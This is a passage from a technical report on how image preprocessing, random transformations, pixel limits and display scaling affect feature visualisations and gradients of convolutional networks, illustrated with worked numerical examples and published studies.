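The coordinates can also hide something that a unit detects. For example, a unit might respond to green and magenta stripes one pixel wide. In Lucid's coordinates, Adam builds these stripes about 480 times more slowly than a broad change in brightness, because the factors of 64 and 7.5 multiply. With plain ascent, the ratio is about 230,000. If the unit also responds weakly to broad bright areas, a short run may produce only those, while a run in plain pixels would probably produce the stripes early on.

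## Resizing, padding, random transformations and per-image standardisation

Channel normalisation and whitening are reversible, so two different display images never give the same model input. Other preprocessing steps discard part of the image. Shrinking, for example, removes fine detail, so many different sharp images produce the same small one. The network responds identically to all of them, so the starting image, the regularisers and the coordinates the optimiser works in determine which one the optimisation loop produces.

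Suppose that the preprocessing map is a matrix, $P(u) = Au$, and that $\delta$ is a change to the picture that it discards, so $A\delta = 0$. With $g$ for the gradient with respect to the model input, the pixel gradient is $A^{\top}g$, and

$$(A^{\top}g)^{\top}\delta = g^{\top}A\delta = 0$$

The pixel gradient is perpendicular to every image change that preprocessing discards, so plain gradient ascent on pixels never adds or removes such changes, whatever the network.

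### Averaging blocks of pixels

Let the display image be twice as wide and twice as high as the model input, and let $P$ replace each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average:

$$x = \frac{u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4}{4}$$

All four pixels receive the same gradient, $g/4$. If the starting noise gives a block the values 0.6 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.6 in the bottom row, the network receives their average, 0.5. Raising this average to 0.7 adds 0.2 to every pixel, so the top row becomes 0.8 and 0.6, the bottom row becomes 0.6 and 0.8, and the checkerboard stays as strong as before.

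When resizing averages each two-by-two block of pixels, the network receives only the block's average. The differences between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals (a checkerboard pattern) have no effect on the activation. For a 448-pixel colour picture and a 224-pixel model input, these differences make up 451,584 of the picture's 602,112 independent values. If optimisation starts from a random picture, they keep their initial values and appear as fine grain, which a viewer could mistake for the high-frequency noise that networks cause. Replacing each block of the finished picture with its average distinguishes the two, because it removes the leftover grain without changing the activation.

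Adam also keeps the grain, since pixels with the same gradient at every step take the same steps. A weak penalty, $\lambda\sum(u-0.5)^2$, removes it. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step of plain ascent multiplies the differences within a block by $1-2\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, less than 1% of the grain is left after 2,560 steps. The decorrelated Fourier coordinates smooth each step across neighbouring blocks, so the picture gains soft transitions inside a block that are not based on information from the network.

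### Interpolation and anti-aliasing

Most resizing code interpolates instead of averaging blocks. Bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from the four original pixels nearest to its position. When an image shrinks by half, that position is usually the centre of a 2 × 2 block, so the result is the same as block averaging. With larger reductions, some original pixels have no effect on the result. The table assumes the common convention that lines up the outer edges of the original and resized images.

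| Reduction | Pixels in a block | Pixels that affect the result | Pixels with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4 | none |
| 3 times | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| 4 times | 16 | 4 | 75% |

Anti-aliasing widens the average as the reduction grows, so every pixel contributes. A fourfold reduction still turns 16 numbers into one, but the gradient varies smoothly across the picture. Without anti-aliasing, the optimiser changes a lattice of small squares and leaves the pixels between them unchanged. If the starting image is black and the unit responds to white, the squares turn white and the network receives a plain white image, while three quarters of the picture before resizing is still black.

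"Resized to 224 pixels" isn't enough information to reproduce a gradient, because the target size, interpolation method and anti-aliasing are separate settings. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a study of image pipeline speed, lists all three, and many of its pipelines resize to 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation and anti-aliasing off.

Enlarging a small picture to the model's input size discards nothing, but the network cannot receive detail finer than the small picture can hold. Enlarging a finished picture affects only what the viewer sees. A Lucid notebook that reproduces Olah and colleagues' examples of noise doubles the size of 64-pixel pictures by repeating each pixel to make the artefacts more obvious, whereas smooth interpolation would have softened them.

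### Per-image standardisation

Channel normalisation uses the same constants for every image. Per-image standardisation uses the image's own mean and standard deviation, so it discards the overall brightness and contrast. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization* calculates both over all $N$ numbers in the image, with the three colours together:

$$x_i = \frac{u_i - m}{s}, \qquad s = \max\!\big(\text{standard deviation},\, 1/\sqrt{N}\big)$$

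The lower limit prevents division by zero when the image is uniform. For a 224-pixel colour image it is about 0.0026, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file, so it rarely matters.

If someone multiplies every pixel by a positive number $c$ and adds $b$, the mean becomes $cm+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $cs$. The model input doesn't change:

$$\frac{(cu_i+b)-(cm+b)}{cs} = \frac{u_i-m}{s} = x_i$$

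The activation is therefore flat in two directions, a uniform change of brightness and a change along the centred image $u-m$, which alters only the contrast. The gradient must be orthogonal to both. Differentiating $m$ and $s$ as well as $u_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(g_i - \overline{g} - x_i\,\overline{gx}\Big)$$

where a bar means an average over the image. The second term removes the part of $g$ that would change the brightness, and the third removes the part that would change the contrast.

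In a four-pixel example, let $u = (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6)$, so that $m = 0.5$, $s = 0.1$ and $x = (-1, 1, -1, 1)$. A unit's activation is the first pixel of the model input, $a = x_1$. Its gradient with respect to the display image is $(5, 0, -5, 0)$. The gradient is as large in magnitude at the third pixel as at the first, even though the unit has no weight on the third. This is because darkening the third pixel lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, and both changes raise $x_1$ towards zero. A picture of this gradient would show a dark spot that isn't in the unit's filter.

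The factor $1/s$ makes the step size depend on the picture's contrast. Doubling the contrast, to $u = (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7)$, halves the gradient, so a step of plain ascent changes the pixels half as much. A pixel change of a given size also has half the effect on the activation. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step therefore raises the activation by 0.53 from the first picture but by only 0.13 from the second.

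Plain ascent also increases the contrast by itself. Because the gradient is orthogonal to the centred image, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length after a step:

$$\lVert (u-m) + \eta\nabla_u a \rVert^2 = \lVert u-m\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert\nabla_u a\rVert^2$$

The contrast grows at every step until the gradient vanishes or pixels reach their limits, and each later step has less effect. In the example, the first step raises the standard deviation from 0.100 to 0.106. A longer run or a higher learning rate can therefore produce a more vivid picture of the same unit.

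Adam can also change the brightness. If the gradient over four pixels is $(3, -1, -1, -1)$, its entries sum to zero, so plain gradient ascent does not change the mean. With a step size of 0.01, Adam's first step raises the first pixel by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01, so the mean falls by 0.005 with no effect on the activation.

If a network's inputs are standardised per image, a picture's overall brightness and contrast aren't evidence about the unit. A faint spot on a dark field and a strong spot on a light one can give the same model input. The picture still shows which areas are lighter than others, and the relative sizes of those differences. A colour cast is also informative under TensorFlow's version, which standardises the channels together, because adding red alone changes the relation between them. Standardising each channel separately removes the cast too.

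A starting image of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 looks plain grey on screen, but per-image standardisation amplifies the noise a hundredfold before it reaches the network.

Leaving standardisation out of the loop lets the optimiser reach activations that no correctly preprocessed picture could produce. Every standardised image has a norm of $\sqrt{N}$, unless it is nearly uniform, but an optimiser that changes $x$ directly can move to images with other norms. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) had a related problem when optimising the latent of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The latent is a compressed array that a decoder turns into a picture. Values outside −3 to 3 were rare in the decoder's training, and it made oversaturated pictures from them. One of their remedies adds a penalty when the latent's mean differs from 0 or its standard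 deviation differs from 1, so the penalty sets the latent's overall level and spread rather than the feature.

### Greyscale, brain scans and sound

A common greyscale conversion keeps one number for each pixel:

$$y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

If a researcher optimises a colour picture for a greyscale network, plain gradient ascent on RGB raises a pixel's red, green and blue values in the ratio 0.51 : 1 : 0.19, which is yellowish green. Where less light increases the unit's activation, ascent subtracts the same colour and leaves purple. Adam's first step on RGB adds grey. Plain ascent in Lucid's colour coordinates adds a colour that is nearly grey, 0.96 : 1 : 0.96. The network receives no colour information, so every tint in these pictures comes from the conversion formula and the optimiser.

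Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, trained a sex classifier on brain scans from 1,854 people. They scaled each scan's intensities to the range from 0 to 1. If they did this in the usual way, by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range, they removed information about each scan's overall brightness and contrast. An optimisation loop that included this step would give the brightest voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) an unusual gradient, because changing its value would rescale all the others in a scan of 7.2 million voxels. The scans had also been warped to fit a standard brain, which removes most differences in overall size, so a picture made for this classifier can't show whether it would have used those differences.

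Eitel and colleagues also trained two networks to detect artificial lesions in scan slices, so they knew what the pictures should contain. One network learned soft, round lesions and the other learned sharp squares. In the third layer, pictures for the first included a honeycomb of circles, and pictures for the second included rectangles of several sizes. The pictures evidently showed the lesions' shape even though brightness was uncertain. The pictures for the sex classifier remained hard to interpret, even though the classifier reached 92% accuracy.

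An audio network may receive a magnitude spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time but not its phase. Reversing the sign of the whole waveform leaves the spectrogram unchanged, so both waveforms produce the same activation, and the activation can't determine which one an optimiser finds.

### Random jitter, scaling and rotation

The random transformations in activation maximisation are meant to discard information. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues pad the picture by 16 pixels at every step, shift it at random by up to 16 pixels (jitter), and scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05. They then rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding. They transform a temporary copy, and the gradient passes back through the transformations to the original picture.

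With $T$ for one random combination of transformations, the loop no longer maximises the activation of the picture itself. It maximises an average over all the combinations:

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[a(P(Tu))\big]$$

Randomly shifting the image between optimisation steps, known as jitter, evens out the checkerboards that strided convolutions leave in the gradient. With three equal weights and a stride of two pixels, the gradient along a row alternates between 2 and 1. A one-pixel shift swaps these values, so using it in half of the optimisation steps gives every pixel an average of 1.5. Broad shapes survive because a one-pixel shift hardly changes them. Deeper layers have a coarser grid and need larger shifts. In the InceptionV1 layer that Lucid's tutorial uses, neighbouring grid positions are 16 pixels apart in the image, so a jitter of 16 pixels covers every alignment with the grid.

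Lucid's tutorial notebook reports the objective for channel 476 of that layer after 512 steps:

| Transformations | Objective |
|---|---|
| None | 2,420 |
| Jitter of 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| Full set: padding, jitter, scaling by 0.80 to 1.19, rotation by up to 10 degrees, more jitter | 1,196 |
| Lucid's defaults | 1,151 |

Slight jitter lowers the activation by 23%, and the full set of transformations lowers it by 51%. The pictures aren't necessarily worse. Without transformations, the optimiser can raise the activation by arranging individual pixels to suit the network's grid, in patterns that would stop working after a small shift. The reported values also measure different things, because each is the activation of a transformed copy and not of the displayed picture.

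Padding may lower the value further. If 16 pixels are added to each side of a 128-pixel picture, the border makes up 36% of the enlarged area, before the jitter crops some of it away. If the objective averages the channel over all positions, a border that only weakly activates the channel lowers the average. A fairer comparison would measure each finished picture twice, once untransformed and once averaged over many random transformations. The picture made without transformations should score higher on the first measurement and might well score lower on the second.

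The notebook for Olah and colleagues' noise figures makes a less controlled comparison. Its noisy example uses plain pixels and no transformations, while its transformation robustness example adds transformations and also uses Lucid's default Fourier and colour coordinates. The cleaner result therefore can't be due to the transformations alone. The last part of the notebook has a separate switch for each change.

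The 2017 recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used Lucent's default rotation, scaling and cropping to visualise concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that stand for concepts such as "horse" or "boat".

There is less agreement on how strong the transformations should be. The *Feature Visualization* port of Lucid rotates by up to 45 degrees and scales by 0.5 to 1.5 by default, far more than Olah and colleagues did. Rotation that strong could hide a feature's preference for vertical edges. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried four strengths for each kind of transformation on Stable Diffusion's latent and chose a mild setting, with a jitter of 1, rotation by 5 degrees and scaling by 1.1. One position in that latent covers 8 × 8 pixels of the picture, so a jitter of 1 is stronger than it sounds. For one feature, stronger transformations together with the penalty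 on the latent's mean and spread turned a muddy texture into a clear cable, which matched the images that activated the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that such regularisers also help the optimiser escape uninterpretable local maxima. This needs more testing, because the evidence is one feature, judged by eye, with two changes made at once.

Random crops affect the size of the objects that appear. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which exaggerates features in existing photographs, averages the objective over 16 random transformations at each step. Small crops made the result better defined, but using only small crops produced tiny hallucinations, and the full range of sizes gave a better balance. Tiny objects are expected, because if the program enlarges a crop a quarter as wide as the picture to fill the model input, an object in the picture needs to be only a quarter of the width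 that activates the unit most. The crop settings therefore partly determine the size of objects in such a picture, and also their position if the crops favour the centre, as MACO's do.

Some programs overwrite the picture with its transformed version instead of using a temporary copy, so the effects accumulate. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, scaled, shifted and blurred the image itself at each of 20 steps. Twenty equal Gaussian blurs smooth the starting noise as much as one blur 4.5 times as wide, and a pattern from an early step may have moved several times by the end.

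Dai and colleagues also divided the gradient by its norm, so every step had a total length of 0.1. Their networks took 64×64-pixel colour images, each with 12,288 values. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image, 20 steps can change a typical value by at most 0.018, or about 5 of 255 grey levels. Anything more prominent would have to come from a gradient concentrated on a few pixels, the blurred starting image or the way the picture was displayed.

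Eitel and colleagues transformed their images at every 50th step of 256. Rotation, translation and resizing all left artefacts at the edges. Random crops left the final image strongly zoomed, which suggests that their program also kept the transformed version. When they resized, bilinear interpolation gave more contrast than bicubic, which uses more of the surrounding pixels. They use "jitter" to mean a random change of brightness rather than a shift, so anyone copying the term from a methods section needs to check which meaning applies. Jitter settings above 1 made the whole image brighter.

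### Padding before and after normalisation

Fixed channel normalisation gives the same result before or after shifting, scaling and rotating the picture, except at the border. Interpolation takes weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, so subtracting one constant from every pixel value and dividing by another changes the average in the same way.

PyTorch's *Pad* fills the border with zeros by default. If padding comes before normalisation, the border is black, which a torchvision network receives as −2.12 in the red channel. If it comes after, the border is the mean colour. Suppose a unit subtracts each red value from the one to its right and outputs only positive results. If the whole picture is the mean colour, black padding gives this unit an activation of 2.12 along the left edge, and the optimiser starts to brighten that edge. Padding with the mean colour creates no edge, so the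 activation is zero. The displayed picture doesn't include the padding, so a viewer would see a bright strip with no apparent cause.

Padding after normalisation is also closer to the network's usual conditions if the first layer pads its input with zeros, as many convolutional layers do. The PyTorch port normalises first and then pads, shifts, scales and rotates. By default, Lucent fills the border with a mirror image of the picture, which avoids a fixed border colour. If the user chooses a constant border instead, its default value is 0.5, which is mid-grey in display values. If the 0.5 is added after torchvision's normalisation, it corresponds to a light beige with display values of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.52.

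Rotation can expose the border even without jitter. Rotating a 224-pixel picture by 5 degrees leaves empty wedges up to 9 pixels deep at the corners, and Olah and colleagues pad the picture to avoid edge artefacts like these. For medical scans, the right fill value depends on the data. TorchIO, a library for preparing such scans, can pad with a constant or with the mean, median, minimum or maximum of the whole volume. In a brain scan scaled from 0 to 1, padding with the minimum normally continues the dark background, while padding with the mean surrounds the head with grey.

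Padding a picture before per-image standardisation changes the whole model input, not only the border. If a 128-pixel picture has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, adding 16 black pixels on each side lowers the mean to 0.32 and raises the standard deviation to about 0.31. A mid-grey pixel in the centre then reaches the network as 0.58 instead of 0, and the picture inside the border loses a fifth of its contrast.

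## Pixel limits and the scaling of the displayed picture

A screen can only show display values between 0 and 1, but gradient ascent doesn't stop when a pixel reaches either limit. A linear unit's activation has no maximum, so gradient ascent keeps moving pixels past the limits. Deeper units behave similarly. In a network of convolutions, rectifiers and pooling without biases, doubling the model input doubles every activation.

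*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) also describes the opposite case. Some networks contain layers that rescale their own activations, so the contrast of the input has almost no effect on the output. The gradient then does not determine what contrast the picture should have. Both kinds of network need an externally imposed limit on contrast, and the choice of limit affects the picture.

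### Six remedies for one linear unit

Take a unit that reads three grey pixels:

$$a = 4u_1 + 0.4u_2 - 2u_3$$

All three pixels start at 0.5, which gives an activation of 1.2. Ten steps of plain ascent on $u$ with a learning rate of 0.05 take them to 2.5, 0.7 and −0.5, where the activation is 11.28. Screens can't show the first or third value. Clipping replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, so the displayed picture is (1, 0.7, 0), which gives an activation of 4.28. Publishing this picture with the optimiser's final activation overstates the unit's response to it by a factor of 2.6.

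The table compares this with five other remedies. The first three rows show results after ten steps, with the sigmoid's learning rate set to give the same first step. The last three show the final optimum, with the penalty or norm set so that the first pixel just reaches white.

| Remedy | Values the optimiser reaches | Displayed picture | Activation of the displayed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only at the end | 2.5, 0.7, −0.5 | 1, 0.7, 0 | 4.28 |
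| Clipping at each step | 1, 0.7, 0 | the same | 4.28 |
| Sigmoid inside the optimisation | 0.97, 0.68, 0.08 | the same | 3.99 |
| Penalty on $(u-0.5)^2$ | 1, 0.55, 0.25 | the same | 3.72 |
| Penalty on $(u-0.5)^6$ | 1, 0.82, 0.06 | the same | 4.20 |
| Fixed norm of $u-0.5$ | 1, 0.55, 0.25 | the same | 3.72 |

Clipping at each step and clipping at the end give the same picture here because the gradient at one pixel doesn't depend on the others. For units deeper in a network, it usually does, and the two methods can give different pictures. For example, suppose a unit's activation is highest when $3u_1+u_2=3.9$, and both pixels again start at 0.5. Plain gradient ascent without pixel limits ends at about (1.07, 0.69), and clipping that result lowers the sum to 3.69. If the program clips at each step, the first pixel stops at 1 and the second keeps rising to 0.9. The sum is then 3.9, so the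 displayable picture reaches the unit's maximum activation.

The effect of clipping also depends on where the code applies it. If the program takes an ordinary step and then resets any pixel that has left the range, that pixel can move back when its gradient changes sign. If clipping is part of $g$, its slope is zero outside the range, so a pixel that overshoots the upper limit receives no gradient and stays where it is, even if changes elsewhere in the picture mean that a darker value would now raise the activation.

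Momentum, a running sum of past steps, can delay a pixel's return from its limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi keep 90% of this sum from one step to the next. If a steady gradient holds a pixel at its limit for a long time and then reverses at the same strength, the pixel starts to move back only on about the seventh step.

Nguyen and colleagues give a general update rule that first applies an operation such as blurring to the current image and then adds the gradient step. If the operation is clipping, the last gradient step can still push pixels out of range, so the program has to clip once more before displaying the result.

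### How a sigmoid slows bright and dark pixels

Lucent applies the sigmoid inside the function that produces the image, so the network receives the same bounded picture that the viewer sees.

The sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 at mid-grey to 0.0475 at a pixel value of 0.95. Given the same gradient in $u$, a mid-grey pixel therefore moves about 5 times as far as one at 0.95 under Adam, and about 28 times as far under plain ascent, where the change is proportional to the square of the slope.

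A sigmoid slows saturation but doesn't prevent it. If each pixel has its own $z$ and a steady gradient, Adam with a step size of 0.05 takes 59 steps to go from mid-grey to 0.95. After 125 steps, an 8-bit image file stores the value as pure white. Adam applied directly to $u$ would reach pure white in 10 steps. A run of 2,560 steps is more than enough for either method to saturate the pixel.

Saturated pixels can also stop updating. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, so its computed slope is zero. Well before that point, pixels with different high values of $z$ look almost the same. For example, a $z$ of 3 gives a display value of 0.953 and a $z$ of 6 gives 0.998.

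### Penalties and fixed norms

The two penalties in the table differ in how well they preserve the unit's relative weights. With a squared penalty, a pixel's distance from mid-grey is proportional to its weight. With a sixth-power penalty, it is proportional to the fifth root of the weight, so the second pixel, which has a tenth of the first pixel's weight, ends up 63% as far from grey. A high-power penalty keeps pixels within a range well because it hardly affects small values and rises steeply near the limit, but it makes weak and strong influences look more alike. Clipping can make them look even more alike, since a long enough run takes this unit's picture to (1, 1, 0).

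A penalty is also useful when the data have no display range. *Machine learning for MEG during speech tasks* describes gradient ascent on synthetic recordings of the brain's magnetic field, with a squared penalty to prevent unbounded growth.

For a linear unit, fixing the norm gives the same picture as a squared penalty of suitable strength. But a fixed norm limits the total deviation from grey, not the deviation of each pixel. For example, a 64 × 36 picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of 4.8 around its mean. If 23 pixels, or 1% of the picture, share all of this deviation equally, each is about 1 away from grey, which is twice as far as a screen can show.

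In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues fixed each image's norm at half the average for ImageNet patches of the same size. They chose half because their synthesised patterns tended to occupy only the centre of the patch. After optimisation, they added the mean colour and clipped values to 0–255 for display. Very few pixels were outside that range, so the displayed and optimised pictures should have produced nearly equal activations.

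The fixed norm also made activations comparable across images. Cadena and colleagues searched for sets of images that differed as much as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. Without a common norm, an image could have met that threshold through higher contrast instead of a better pattern.

### Natural pre-images

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method looks for a natural pre-image, a natural-looking image whose representation inside a network has some chosen property. In the first version, published in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), they started from noise and tried to match the representation of a given photograph. Their penalties limited pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.

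They optimised an array with a norm of about 1 and multiplied it by $\sigma$, the average norm of natural images, before it entered the network. They did this because the biases in the first few layers suit a natural range of inputs, although later representations are largely insensitive to scale. In this report's notation, the optimiser changes $z$ and the network receives $x=\sigma z$. They set the weight of the range penalty to $\sigma^6/(HWB^6)$, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image and $B$ is the intended size of the pixel range. The weighted penalty simplifies to

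$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \left|\frac{x_i}{B}\right|^6$$

The scale $\sigma$ cancels out, so the penalty depends only on the pixel values the network receives. The usual $B$ is given as 128 for networks whose inputs are in grey levels relative to the mean. Doubling a pixel value multiplies its contribution to the penalty by 64. The smoothness penalty was scaled in the same way, using a small fraction of $B$, such as 1%, for the typical difference between neighbours. The error in the representation was also divided by the squared norm of the target, so that all the terms had comparable sizes and one setting could work for different networks.

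The 2016 version also covers activation maximisation, and it changes the range penalty in two ways. First, the penalty now depends on the length of the whole RGB deviation from the mean. The older penalty added up the sixth powers of the red, green and blue deviations separately, which Mahendran and Vedaldi thought might slightly bias the colours. For example, the old penalty for a deviation of 80 levels in red alone is nine times as large as for a grey deviation of the same length in RGB space, about 46 levels in each channel. The new penalty is the same for both.

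The second change is a hard limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi set $B$ to 80 and capped each pixel's RGB deviation at 160, resetting the values after each step. They kept the soft penalty because pixels tended to saturate with the hard limit alone. The same happens with the linear unit, because any pixel with a steady gradient eventually reaches its limit.

A limit of 160 on the length of a pixel's RGB deviation from the mean colour doesn't match the range of a screen. With the Caffe channel means, white is about 243 levels from the mean colour and black about 199, so the limit excludes both. But it allows a pixel that deviates only in red to reach 284, above the screen's maximum of 255. In describing the algorithm, Mahendran and Vedaldi mention resetting values to an interval from −160 to 160. If the code applies that interval to each channel separately, black and white are possible, but even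 more of the allowed values fall outside the screen's range.

A test of whether the penalties made pictures easier to interpret showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions from four layers of AlexNet. The participants preferred at least some regularisation at every layer, and strong regularisation for the deepest ones. The test varied the range and smoothness penalties together, so it doesn't show how much limiting the pixel values contributed.

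### Colour saturation and normalisation inside the network

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared AlexNet and VGG-M, which contain normalisation layers, with VGG-VD-16, which doesn't. VGG-VD-16's colours tended to be much more saturated in pictures for convolutional units, but were more washed out in pictures for output classes. They thought the missing layers probably caused both differences.

These layers are part of the network, not the preprocessing map. They divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of nearby channels, so doubling the picture's contrast less than doubles the activation. Channel normalisation uses fixed constants, so it does not have this effect. Mahendran and Vedaldi assume mean-subtracted input throughout, so a different input convention is unlikely to explain the difference in colour.

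Their explanation is plausible for the saturated colours. Without normalisation layers, extra contrast keeps raising the activation, which can outweigh the range penalty. The explanation is much less convincing for the washed-out colours, because the same mechanism should make those more saturated too. The networks also differ in depth and filter size. Mahendran and Vedaldi also divide each activation by the unit's highest value on validation images and by the squared size of the image region it can respond to. This changes the balance between activation and penalty from one unit to the next, which could also affect saturation. Adding or removing normalisation layers in a single architecture would be a better test.

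Exaggerating whatever in a photograph activated VGG-M's first block of layers simply saturated the colours. Strong colours in such a picture therefore needn't indicate a preference for a particular hue.

### Fixed contrast in experiments on neurons

Contrast needs particular care in experiments on the brain, because a neuron may respond more to one image than another simply for having higher contrast. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, a study of the primary visual cortex of five mice.

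The researchers showed each mouse 5,000 different photographs, plus 100 that they repeated ten times, while recording more than 2,000 neurons. They trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, then used gradient ascent to synthesise a most exciting input for each of 150 neurons per mouse. The ascent started from noise, with blurring and a low-pass filter on the gradient to reduce high frequencies. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to a linear version of the model to picture each neuron's linear receptive field.

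After the optimisation, they gave all these images the same mean brightness and root mean square (RMS) contrast, which is the standard deviation of the pixel values. On later days they showed the images to the same neurons. In one mouse they also compared the synthesised images with the best Gabor patterns (striped patches that fade at the edges) and the best of 5,000 new photographs. They matched the brightness and contrast of the Gabor patterns and masked photographs before choosing the best ones.

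| Comparison image | Neurons | Stronger response to the synthesised image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked to the same region | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph without the mask | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Because of the matching, higher overall contrast can't explain the results in the first three rows. The synthesised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, so the pattern itself probably made the difference. The figures may not be typical of all neurons, because Walker and Sinz considered only neurons that both models predicted reasonably well and chose those for which the convolutional network had the largest advantage over the linear model.

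Changing the contrast after optimisation is harmless for a linear unit, because its best pattern is the same at every contrast. A nonlinear unit can respond most strongly to different patterns at different contrasts. Suppose that at contrast $c$ one pattern gives an activation of $c$ and another gives $3c-1$, or zero if that is negative. The second pattern gives the higher activation at a contrast of 1 (2 against 1), but the first does at 0.4 (0.4 against 0.2). Optimising at full contrast would find the second pattern, and reducing its contrast afterwards would produce a picture that isn't the best one at 0.4. Fixing the contrast at every optimisation step avoids this. In Walker and Sinz's experiment, the model's predictions for the synthesised images still had an average correlation of 0.68 with the neurons' responses, so the problem can't have been severe for most neurons.

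Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used a related control in macaques. They looked for images that raised a neuron's activity and images that suppressed it, and gave them all the same norm within the neuron's receptive field, so that contrast elsewhere in the image didn't count. They caution that images with equal RMS contrast can still differ in effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron, because its response also depends on how the contrast is arranged. They couldn't completely rule out such effects, especially for suppression.

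### From the final array to the screen

The last step turns the optimised array into pixel values. If the array is the model input, the program should first undo the channel normalisation. Stretching a torchvision input directly to the range 0–1 without this step leaves a blue tint. In a picture that contains both black and white, black becomes (0, 0.02, 0.07) and white becomes (0.92, 0.96, 1).

Many programs then stretch each picture to its own minimum and maximum:

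$$u' = \frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}$$

If the values run from 0.49 to 0.51, the stretch multiplies the contrast by 50, because it divides by 0.02. The table shows the effect on three features, and the result when all three use the scale of the strongest.

| Range before display | Multiplier, own scale | Displayed range, own scale | Displayed range, one scale for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
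| 0.49 to 0.51 | 50 | 0 to 1 | 0.4875 to 0.5125 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.25 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

When each picture is scaled separately, all three features look equally strong, although the third has 40 times the contrast of the first. A failed run that leaves only faint starting noise would look like a vivid texture. Researchers may not realise that they have stretched a picture, because the Python plotting library Matplotlib stretches greyscale arrays by default, but clips RGB values to the valid range.

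Stretching can also turn a pixel that was lighter than mid-grey into one that is darker. The unlimited result for the three-pixel unit was (2.5, 0.7, −0.5), which stretches to (1, 0.4, 0). Optimisation made the second pixel lighter than mid-grey, but the viewer sees it as darker. The stretch also depends only on the lowest and highest values, so one very bright pixel can leave the rest of the picture with little contrast. Using percentiles as the limits and clipping the few values beyond them reduces this problem.

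Stretching each colour separately to fill the range from 0 to 1 distorts the picture further. If red runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and blue from 0.49 to 0.51, the stretch multiplies differences in red by 5 and differences in blue by 50, which can turn a slight variation in blue into a prominent colour.

Using a single scale for the whole set preserves differences in contrast but makes weak patterns hard to see. A researcher can also show the pictures stretched individually, or print the multiplier beside each stretched picture. Differences in overall contrast may still not reflect the features' strength. They are unrelated to it if the optimiser gave every picture the same norm, and they depend partly on the number of steps if it ran without a penalty.

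An ordinary image file stores values from 0.49 to 0.51 as only six grey levels, 125 to 130. Stretching the contrast after saving the picture therefore gives six widely spaced shades, while stretching the original array before saving gives a smooth range.

Weights and gradients can be negative, so they need a scale on which zero has a fixed shade. With $v$ for a signed value and $m$ for the largest absolute value, the usual choice is

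$$u' = 0.5+\frac{v}{2m}$$

Zero is then mid-grey, positive values are lighter and negative values are darker. Consider two filters, one with weights of −0.2, 0 and 0.8 and the other with −0.8, 0 and 0.2:

| Filter | Stretched to its own minimum and maximum | Zero at mid-grey, $m = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.375, 0.5, 1 |
| −0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.625 |

Min–max stretching shows a weight of zero as dark grey in the first picture and light grey in the second, so a viewer can't tell which pixels each unit ignores. The symmetric scale fixes this by giving zero the same shade in every picture, as Miconi did in his pictures of whitened weights. Using the same $m$ for a whole set of pictures also keeps the strengths comparable. Displaying absolute values would hide whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the activation.

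On a symmetric colour scale, a pixel with a strong positive red weight and no green or blue weight appears pink (1, 0.5, 0.5) rather than red, because the scale maps zero weights to 0.5 instead of 0.

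## Gradient maps and attributions under shifted or rescaled inputs

Gradient maps and attributions explain a network's response to an image without changing it, for example by showing which pixels of a photograph made a classifier give it a high score for "goldfinch". Unlike activation maximisation, which changes an image until part of a network responds strongly to it, they don't use an optimiser, so step sizes and starting images don't matter. Preprocessing still affects them because they use the same gradients, and most of them also depend on which colour counts as zero.

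### Three ways to explain one image

Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for the model input $x$, and let $F(u) = f(P(u))$ be the same score as a function of the display image $u$.

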